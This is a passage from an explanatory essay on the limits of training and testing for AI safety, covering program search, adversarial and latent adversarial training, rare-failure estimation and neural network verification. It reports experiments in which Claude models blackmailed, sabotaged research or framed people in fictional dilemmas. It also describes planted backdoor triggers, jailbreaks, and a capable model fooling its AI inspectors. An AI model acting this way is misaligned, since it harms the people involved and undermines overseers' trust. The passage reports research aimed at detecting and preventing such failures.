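| Parity of 3 unknown positions | 47.0% | 54.3% | 50.1% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 unknown positions | 54.0% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Is it a palindrome? | 87.1% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Is it a prime number? | 51.7% | 58.9% | 52.9% | 100% |
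| Is it prime after adding 47? | 53.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% | 80.6% |
| Parity computed from a SHA-256 hash | 49.0% | 51.2% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

With tools, the method scored 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. Ordinary training still failed with more examples. A network with 75 million parameters fitted 100,000 examples of the ten-position parity perfectly but scored 50.7% on new ones.

Singhal and colleagues also give a lower bound for a form of stochastic gradient descent, and it doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. If training uses each example only to compute slopes rounded to b bits, and there are N possible hidden sets, it needs on the order of √N/2ᵇ fresh examples. With 8-bit slopes and 100 inputs, the bound is about 16,000 examples for ten hidden positions and 10¹² for fifty. The bound for ten positions is well below the 100,000 examples with which training failed, so it doesn't fully explain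 that failure.

The "five guesses" can involve much more than five tries, because a model with tools can test ideas before it commits to a program. Three unknown positions out of 100 give 161,700 possible sets, and a short script can check them all. Ten positions give about 17 trillion, too many for a quick check, but Gaussian elimination makes trying them unnecessary. On average, only two parities of any size fit 100 random examples. The model therefore only has to guess that the label is a parity, and then it can write code that calculates the hidden set. Without tools, it solved only the parity of all positions, which requires no such calculation.

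Asking for a program made the difference, because a program can state the rule exactly. When GPT-5-Thinking instead had to label new inputs directly, it scored 79% on the ten-position parity and 62% on primes, even with tools and all 200 examples. Two general-purpose agents that build machine-learning models, with the same model and tools, stayed near chance on most tasks. Programs can also work at other lengths. From examples of length 10, the method found programs for three-position parity that remained perfect at length 100, while the trained networks fell to about 50%. On five ordinary data tables, where there may be no exact rule to find, the method did about as well as standard techniques.

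### How many guesses are enough?

The number of proposals needed depends on p, the probability that a single proposal is good. If proposals are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and finding the first good one takes 1/p proposals on average. Singhal and colleagues call 1/p the *effective search size*. Five proposals include a good one 83% of the time when p = 30%, but only 0.5% of the time when p = 0.1%. At that lower rate, a 95% chance of finding a good one takes about 3,000 proposals.

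If a search draws programs uniformly from all strings of L characters and only one string is correct, it needs about 128ᴸ draws on average. This number is 1/p, where p is the probability that a draw is correct. Sampling programs from a language model can make it far smaller. Like coverage in reinforcement learning, p measures how much the model has already learned, but here a single success is enough because the search can keep the program it finds.

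The search also has to identify a good program. This is easy for parities, because a wrong set of bits almost never passes 100 random tests. But a program that errs on 1% of inputs passes all 100 tests 37% of the time. With five candidates and 100 held-out examples, the study's general guarantee is only that, with 95% confidence, the chosen program's error is at most 35 percentage points above the level that counts as good.

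Two of the harder tasks were checking whether a number is prime and doing the same check after adding 47. Adding 47 makes the correct program only a few characters longer, yet accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. Singhal and colleagues take the 80.6% as a sign that the model does more than recall familiar rules. The drop suggests that p still depends heavily on how familiar the rule is, and that a program's length is a poor guide to how easily a model will find it.

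SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input so that changing one bit changes about half of the output. Because Python includes it, a program that computes the label could be short. But the examples give almost no clue that SHA-256 is involved, and a program that uses a different hash function or input format scores about 50%. This is a needle problem unless the model happens to try exactly the right combination.

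Singhal and colleagues' procedure uses the scores only at the end, whereas evolutionary systems use them to guide the search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, replaces random mutation with Gemini language models that propose changes to existing programs. An automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. A language model can change ten related lines at once and keep the program working, which random mutation almost never does. But using the scores to guide the search doesn't help if every wrong program scores 50%, as with a hidden parity.

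### Quick to check, hard to find

In July 2026 a search of this kind settled the *Jacobian conjecture*, a famous problem in mathematics. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, meaning that no two nearby points land on the same spot. According to the conjecture, any such polynomial map must also be reversible as a whole.

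Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with the company's language model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. It is a map F from three complex numbers to three. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place:

F(0, 0, −¼) = F(1, −3/2, 13/2) = F(−1, 3/2, 13/2) = (−¼, 0, 0).

Checking this takes only arithmetic. For example, the third component of F is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at the second point is 2 + 4½ − 6½ = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the whole counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

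The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, why brute force would be unlikely to find the counterexample. It is a polynomial map of degree seven in three variables. A general polynomial of that kind has 120 coefficients, so the map's three components have 360 in total. The determinant of such a map can have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. Even if every coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

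Mathematicians later worked out the map's structure, which makes the cancellation less surprising. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be split into a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three factors can be the linear one. The counterexample is a disguised form of this multiplication, so three different inputs can give the same product. A search that uses this structure has far fewer possibilities to try than one that varies 360 separate coefficients.

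### Where the good guesses come from

A language model that proposes programs or polynomials is itself trained by gradient descent. Its training objective, predicting the next token of existing text, has a usable slope. That text includes many programs and proofs, so the trained model is likely to produce useful pieces of code and mathematics. When one of Singhal and colleagues' models looked for a rule behind 100-digit numbers, it first tried simple patterns in the digits, then remainders after division, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a well-known method for recognising primes. The model could use its 100 examples to confirm that test, but a network trained on them from scratch could never have learned it.

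Gradient descent trains a model on many past solutions, using a training objective that has a slope. This makes the model more likely to guess well on new problems, whose own objectives may have no slope. Discrete search then tries the guesses and keeps the ones that pass an exact check.

Singhal and colleagues expect p to fall as programs become longer, combine more parts or look less like the training data. If a program needs ten separate ideas and the model gets each right half the time, p is about one in a thousand. With forty ideas, it is about one in a trillion. If the search can test each idea separately, it needs only about two tries per idea, but someone has to provide a test for each one.

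## Can training make a system safe on inputs it has never met?

Training lowers an average, but a safety specification usually covers every input in some set. Write ℓ(θ, x) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on input x. Training looks for parameters that make

E[ℓ(θ, x)]

small, where E is the average over inputs drawn from a training distribution. A typical specification requires that

for every x in the set, the model's behaviour on x is acceptable.

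One bad input violates the specification, however rare it is, but barely changes the average.

Suppose a model fails on one input in 10¹² and training draws a billion inputs. The chance that at least one of them is a failing input is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10⁹) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, the failure adds nothing to any gradient, and training goes exactly as it would if those inputs did not exist. The loss can therefore converge to a very low value while the failure stays in place. Even an exact average over all inputs would give the failing ones a weight of only 10⁻¹².

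Such a failure may not stay rare once people use the model. At ten billion requests a day, a failing input arrives after 100 days on average. It arrives sooner if the requests differ from the training data in a way that makes failing inputs more likely, and someone who knows a failing input can send it at once. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives these as reasons to care about behaviour that never shows up in training.

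If a system's failure rate is lower than the probability of the least likely input, then it has no failures on any possible input. But for prompts of 100 tokens, each equally likely to be any of 50,000, that probability is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and no practical amount of sampling can show that a failure rate is so low.

### Errors that average out

Failures can survive training even when they are not hidden. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. A classifier had to tell which sphere a point was on. One kind of network effectively computes

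α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + αₙxₙ²

and answers "inner" if the sum is below 1. It is right on every point only if every coefficient α lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, such a network made no errors on ten million test points, yet most of its coefficients were outside that range.

For example, in 500 dimensions, half the coefficients could be 0.5 and the other half 1.1, all of them wrong. A random point's squared length is spread over all 500 axes, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, times the squared radius. That gives about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, so the classifier is right about typical points on both. It misclassifies fewer than one random point in 10³³. But a point on the inner sphere that lies exactly on an axis with coefficient 1.1 gives a sum of 1.1, so the classifier puts it on the outer sphere.

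The failure is too rare for random testing to find, but a search would find it by following the slope that leads to it. If we keep the network fixed and move a point along the sphere in the direction that raises the sum, the sum climbs smoothly from 0.8 to 1.1.

### Training on the failures a search can find

*Adversarial training* uses such searches to improve a model. It alternates between searching for inputs on which the current model fails and training the model to behave well on them. In place of the average, it tries to lower the worst case:

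minimise over θ the maximum over x of ℓ(θ, x).

For image classifiers, the search usually covers small changes to a photograph. For language models, it covers prompts, including *jailbreaks*, which get a model to do things its safety training was meant to prevent.

A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the worst loss, but the inner search gives only a lower bound, because it can miss the worst input whether or not it finds other bad ones. If the search always found the worst input, a low loss there would mean a low loss on every input.

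Adversarial training therefore works only as well as its inner search. That search is easy on the spheres. But suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains one particular 64-bit code, and partly correct codes have no effect. This is a needle problem, and until the search finds the code, adversarial training has no examples of the misbehaviour to train on. In experiments with deliberately hidden triggers, researchers have found that safety training, including adversarial training, can leave the hidden behaviour in place.

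Wu and Hilton note that training a model against one search method generally gives weak protection against another. The model may learn to handle the features that the first method exploits, while the underlying weakness remains.

The trainer also has to recognise a failure when the search produces one. With photographs, we can usually assume that a barely visible change leaves the correct label the same, but there is no such rule for computer programs or business plans. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group where Wu and Hilton did their work, considers a scheme in which a group of AI models inspects each output and reports whether it is catastrophic. One part of the scheme looks for inputs that make catastrophes likely, and another trains the model to avoid causing them. ARC sees two main obstacles: a model more capable than its inspectors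 might fool them, and if catastrophes are rare, even measuring how often they happen takes far too many samples.

### When a search finds nothing

A gradient-based search may find no failing input only because the gradient is uninformative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or vanishingly small. The usual searches had failed against these seven, but searches better suited to each defence found failing images, breaking six defences completely and the other one partly.

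Rounding is the simplest example of this effect. If a classifier rounds every pixel before using it, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so a search that follows the slope stops where it started. But the classifier may be as easy to fool as it was without the rounding.

If random guessing finds failures that the gradient search misses, this suggests a fault in the test, because a working gradient search should do at least as well as random guessing. If random guessing finds no additional failures, the result is less informative, because both methods miss failures that occur on only a few isolated inputs.

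### Searching among activations

Instead of looking for an input, a trainer can look for a dangerous state inside the network. The numbers that a network's units pass from one layer to the next are its *activations*. They vary continuously, even when the input is text, so a search among them has slopes to follow. *Latent adversarial training* adds a small disturbance δ to the activations at some layer, chooses δ to make the model behave as badly as possible, and trains the model to behave well anyway. If h(x) is the activation and g is the rest of the network, it tries to

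minimise the average over x of the maximum over δ of ℓ(g(h(x) + δ)),

where the length of δ may not exceed some limit r.

Suppose that in the model with the 64-bit code, one unit outputs 1 if the code is present and 0 otherwise, and later layers produce bad behaviour when it outputs 1. Searching for the code is hopeless, but a search over activations only has to push that one number from 0 towards 1, and it can follow the slope if the later layers respond gradually. Training can then weaken the link between the unit and the bad behaviour without anyone learning the code. Wu and Hilton point out that the method can therefore be effective even when a search over inputs is hard. In 2024 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that the method made language models more resistant to jailbreaks, with much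 less computation than a strong earlier method.

The limit r is hard to choose. In the example, a limit of 0.1 never moves the unit far enough to matter. With a very large limit, the search finds activations that no input can produce, and training against them may damage the model's ordinary behaviour for no benefit. The search can also miss a bad direction among thousands of harmless ones, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

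### Recovering a planted trigger

When someone plants a trigger by training a language model on examples, the model tends to memorise them, so text sampled from it can contain fragments of them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), from researchers at Microsoft, describes a scanner for tampered models that collects candidate triggers from this text. The researchers also found that a model's outputs and internal attention patterns look different when the trigger is present, and the scanner uses these differences to score the candidates. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance, and it recovered working triggers from a range of models.

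The memorised text greatly narrows the search, and the internal patterns show when a guess is partly right. A recovered trigger is also easy to confirm by running the model with and without it. But the method depends on these traces. A failure that arose by accident need not correspond to any set of training examples, so the scanner may have nothing to extract. A clean scan is therefore good evidence against the kinds of tampering the scanner can detect, but little evidence against other failures.

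### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Wu and Hilton aimed to estimate how likely rare failures are, a more modest goal than finding or removing them. They studied three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that always output the token with the highest score. They defined eight kinds of random input text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words, and asked how often each model would output a particular token.

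To find the correct probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each kind of text. For each combination of model and text, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could then run the model up to 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With plain sampling, even the most likely of these tokens would appear less than once on average, so most estimates would be zero.

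*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, one that favours the rare output, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is the new one, the probability of the output equals

E[p(x)/q(x) · 1(x produces the output)],

where the average is over inputs from q and 1(…) is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that under q half of all inputs produce the output, and that each of these is 500 million times likelier than it was under p. Each success then counts as 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the average is 10⁻⁹. A few hundred runs are enough to measure it.

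Wu and Hilton built two such methods, both using gradients to find good inputs. One raises the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. The position-by-position method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on such combinations.

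*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability of a rare output without needing to find an input that produces it. The better of two versions records the activations just before the output for n ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target token. For 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual once in 30,000 inputs. The two would almost never occur together in plain sampling, but the sample contains about two unusual examples of each part, and combining them gives an estimate of around 10⁻⁹.

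The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, in which case the estimate is wrong.

Both kinds of method beat plain sampling in the experiments, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton are more interested in methods like activation extrapolation, because importance sampling, like adversarial training, depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. If no search can find one, importance sampling estimates the probability of failure as zero. For a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible. But the hash behaves like 256 random bits, so we can estimate the probability of any particular output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding an input that produces it.

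An estimate of the probability of failure could also serve as a training objective. If it changes smoothly with the model's parameters, gradient descent can lower it. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. With activation extrapolation, training could also reduce the probability of failures that nobody has found.

### How bad is an estimate of zero?

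The ranking of the methods depends on how one scores their errors. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This allows the methods to be compared, but nobody would know the true probabilities of rare failures in a deployed system.

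*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and texts but scored the unadjusted estimates, with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced those tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

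Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that reaches a rare event in stages, each much more likely than the event itself. It starts with a population of typical activations and scores each by how close the target token comes to being the model's most likely output. It discards the activations that score below a threshold, replaces them with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. If one activation in ten survives each stage, nine stages reach an event with probability 10⁻⁹.

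When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation did best because its errors were mostly overestimates, so someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. The staged method can also underestimate badly if its assumptions about typical activations are wrong, as they sometimes were for hexadecimal text.

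All these results concern single tokens in small models given random text. The failures people worry about involve long outputs and sequences of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest one could define such failures formally, for example by having a second model judge whether a program contains a bug, but their experiments don't test this.

### Estimates without running the network

ARC's broader aim is to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure instead of its outputs. *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing it once takes about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes roughly three million. The separate measurements are enough only if we know that the conditions are independent. If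 they always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC conjectures that every network has a short explanation of its structure that allows estimates at least as accurate as those from sampling, in the same computing time. An algorithm would read the explanation, so it need not make sense to a person. In a stronger version of the conjecture, another algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training.

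ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a first case in which this works. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network of successive layers. ARC's algorithm calculates the network's average output for random Gaussian inputs without running the network. It starts with the known input distribution and works out statistics such as means, variances and correlations for each layer from those of the layer before.

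For example, if the input t to a single ReLU unit is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a short integral shows that the average of max(0, t) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it to within 0.001 by sampling takes about 340,000 draws.

For networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, ARC's algorithm matches the accuracy of sampling and runs faster by a factor of n, if n is large enough. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was even greater for rare events. N samples give almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N, but with about as much arithmetic, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, however, because ARC had not optimised the code for the hardware.

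The networks in this study had random weights, which keeps the statistics simple. Training introduces more complicated dependencies between units that the current algorithm would miss. ARC hopes to extend the algorithm to trained networks and then to train networks directly on its estimates. Ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event, but an estimate based on the weights could show how the event might come about, and gradient descent could then make it less likely. In a small demonstration, ARC successfully used such estimates to train one network to imitate another, but the method did no better than ordinary training.

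### Fixing failures that nobody has found

The case for relying on training is that it can fix failures nobody has found. Correcting a network's behaviour on some inputs can correct it on others it has never met, just as training on easy star graphs taught a model to solve hard ones. Suppose a model fails with probability σ(a) on common inputs and σ(a + b) on a rare kind that is missing from the training data, where σ is the logistic function and a and b are parameters. If b is 0, both kinds of failure have the same cause. Training on common inputs lowers a, and at a = −10 the model fails on only 0.005% of either kind of input. If b is 20, failures on the rare inputs have a separate cause. At a = −10, the model still fails on 99.995% of the rare inputs, and the slope of the training loss in b is exactly zero.

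How far safety training carries over therefore depends on how much the failures have in common, which is a question for experiments. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied it with older versions of Anthropic's language model Claude. Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. The table shows the results of further training:

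| Added training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, while in the tests the model has to act and can use tools such as email. Even so, training on the advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten them to fit its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why, and without that rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%.

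Training on cases like the tests did not improve results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on these audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test is risky because it removes the visible sign of a problem without reducing the problem much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

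In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In another, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. When Kutasov and colleagues made ordinary safety exercises more varied, for instance by listing tools that the model had no reason to use, misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell faster.

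Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models trained on identical examples of good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they were first trained on. The examples alone therefore don't determine how a model will behave in other situations.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Training a model on documents that promote misaligned behaviour made it less aligned in situations close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after training the model to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests of conversation and independent work. On those tests, models trained on documents about aligned behaviour scored about the same as models trained on the misaligned ones. The models, documents and later training all differed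 from Anthropic's, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

The evidence for generalisation is stronger for failures that researchers can already measure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

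Anthropic's own researchers remain cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, in which the most obvious form of training was the one that failed to generalize. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who only read a model's text may miss remaining problems.

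Even the best of these results are averages over test cases, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own. The drop from 22% to 1% is a 22-fold improvement, but reaching one in 10¹² would take a further ten-billion-fold improvement, and a few thousand test dilemmas could not show whether training had achieved it.

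## What can testing and proof establish about a digital system?

Showing that a system fails on fewer than one request in 10¹² takes about three trillion random tests without a failure. The figure comes from a short calculation. If the system fails on a random input with probability p, then n tests all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This is 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of n tests all passing would be less than 5%. So when n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Three hundred tests without a failure give an upper limit of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

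The rule assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as real use, that the failure rate stays constant from one test to the next, and that the tester notices every failure. An attacker who searches for failing inputs violates the first assumption, however many tests the system has passed.

### A million years of testing

Critical aircraft systems have requirements in the range where the rule of three becomes hopeless. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for the first failure:

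| Copies under test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because one failure is very little evidence about a failure rate. By the rule of three, reaching 95% confidence requires testing three times as long without any failure, or about 340 years on 10,000 copies.

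Tests can run faster than real time if the system rarely receives input. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system with one input a month would take only 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second to test. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, and testers can't slow it down.

Engineers also repair the bugs that tests reveal, so one might hope to measure how quickly the failure rate falls and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six recorded stages of repair. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs per second, the aircraft requirement allows about one failure in 4 × 10¹⁴ inputs, and the trend reaches that rate after 23 repairs.

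Engineers have to see the 23rd bug before they can repair it, and it causes a failure only once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs per second, a failure takes 340,000 years on average to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Each repair improves the program but makes the next bug harder to find. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that a trend fitted to a few frequent bugs continues through many rare ones.

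Redundancy protects against software failures less than it might seem to, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two versions would fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

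A realistic test can miss this dependence. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10⁵ hours, with a shared failure once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Someone who then assumed that the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. The same problem arises for a group of AI monitors that learned from similar data.

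### A counter and a leap day

Some engineers reject this style of reasoning about software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) objects to the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. It gives the example of a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on each run and fails when the counter wraps around to zero. The program succeeds 65,535 times and always fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a fault and fails the next day.

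They prefer to rely on careful development, including mathematical proof where feasible, and point to civil aviation's record. When they wrote, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to the industry's standard, DO-178B or its successor, failed to implement its requirements.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that the leap-day program shows a textbook sampling mistake. A proper test would have drawn from all the dates on which the program would run. Statisticians also have methods for programs that carry information from one run to the next. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, similarly objects that the examples violate the conditions of the model they are supposed to refute. Littlewood and Strigini also note that citing aviation's thirty years without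 such an accident is itself a loosely stated statistical argument.

They also give a case where testing was enough. The software protecting the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, because other protections backed it up. Engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence through statistical testing. By the rule of three, about 3,000 demands without a failure are enough for 95% confidence.

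Both sides accept that testing can't establish a rate like 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service. For modest targets, the reply seems right. But a tester can sample dates properly only if they realise that dates matter, and the counter and the leap day show how easily someone can overlook such a condition. A reactor protection system responds to rare, separate events, but an AI agent that keeps notes and files over weeks of work is much more like the program with the counter.

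A clean record is also weak evidence of reliability unless failures would probably have shown up in it. Software that fails once in 100,000 hours passes a 10,000-hour test 90% of the time, and software that fails once in a million hours passes it 99% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes them. Ladkin (2005), drawing on Littlewood and Strigini, explains that a feasible test can leave us confident of less than one failure in a million hours only if we were already about that confident before it.

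### From points to ranges

Testing can establish much more when each result also limits the outputs at nearby inputs. Suppose a system's output changes by at most K for each unit change in input. If tests are spaced h apart, every input between them is within h/2 of a tested one, so its output differs from a tested output by at most Kh/2. For example, if K = 2 and the output is at most 49 at every whole number tested, it can't exceed 50 anywhere between them.

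A program with branches may have no such K, because its output can jump between neighbouring inputs. Without looking inside the program, the only way to rule out a failure between two tests is to try every input, and a function of just two 32-bit numbers has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take 585 years. Neural networks usually have a finite K, but a grid with only ten brightness levels for each of 784 pixels has 10⁷⁸⁴ points.

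A proof avoids the grid by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units, and an output that adds them up:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the specification says that y must never exceed 1.5. *Interval bounds* carry the range of x through the network one operation at a time. Since x is between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This bound holds for every input, but it doesn't prove the specification, because the calculation ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x and can't both be 1.

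Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound than the intervals did. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, including the infinitely many that would go untested, so the specification holds.

A linear bound avoids the split here. For t between −1 and 1, max(0, t) is at most (t + 1)/2, so h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. Modern verification tools pass linear bounds like these through a network instead of plain intervals.

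Gradient methods can help tighten the bound. The function max(0, t) has many valid linear lower bounds, because it is at least αt for every α between 0 and 1. The α that gives the tightest final bound depends on the rest of the network, so a tool can adjust the values of α by gradient ascent. If the search gets stuck, the bound is looser than it could be but still true. Nobody has to show that the search converges, because the bound is provably valid wherever the search stops.

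### When the cases double

In larger networks the lines leave gaps too, and the tool has to split the problem into cases. Each unit that could be on or off gives two cases, so k such units give up to 2ᵏ, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units. Good bounds remove many cases. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x + 3) is always on when x is between −1 and 1, so it never needs a split. Many combinations are also impossible, and a tool can stop splitting a case as soon as its bound is good enough.

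No known verification method is fast on every network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is *NP-complete*. A proposed violation is quick to check by running the network on it, but finding one is NP-hard.

A short construction shows why networks are this hard. Take the clause "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 or 1. The expression

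1 − max(0, c − a − b)

is 0 if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and otherwise 1, so one ReLU unit can evaluate the clause. A network can add up the values of all the clauses in a formula. To keep the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1, it can also compute a − max(0, 2a − 1) for each variable, which is zero only when a is 0 or 1. Asking whether the network can satisfy every clause while all these extra outputs are zero is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. A verifier that handled every network quickly would therefore be a fast SAT solver. OpenAI's new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't provide one, because its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

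### What the verification tools can handle

Worst cases needn't be typical, so researchers hold an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared thirteen tools on 3,618 problems from 30 sets. The previous competition had eight teams and 25 sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The sizes vary enormously:

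| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
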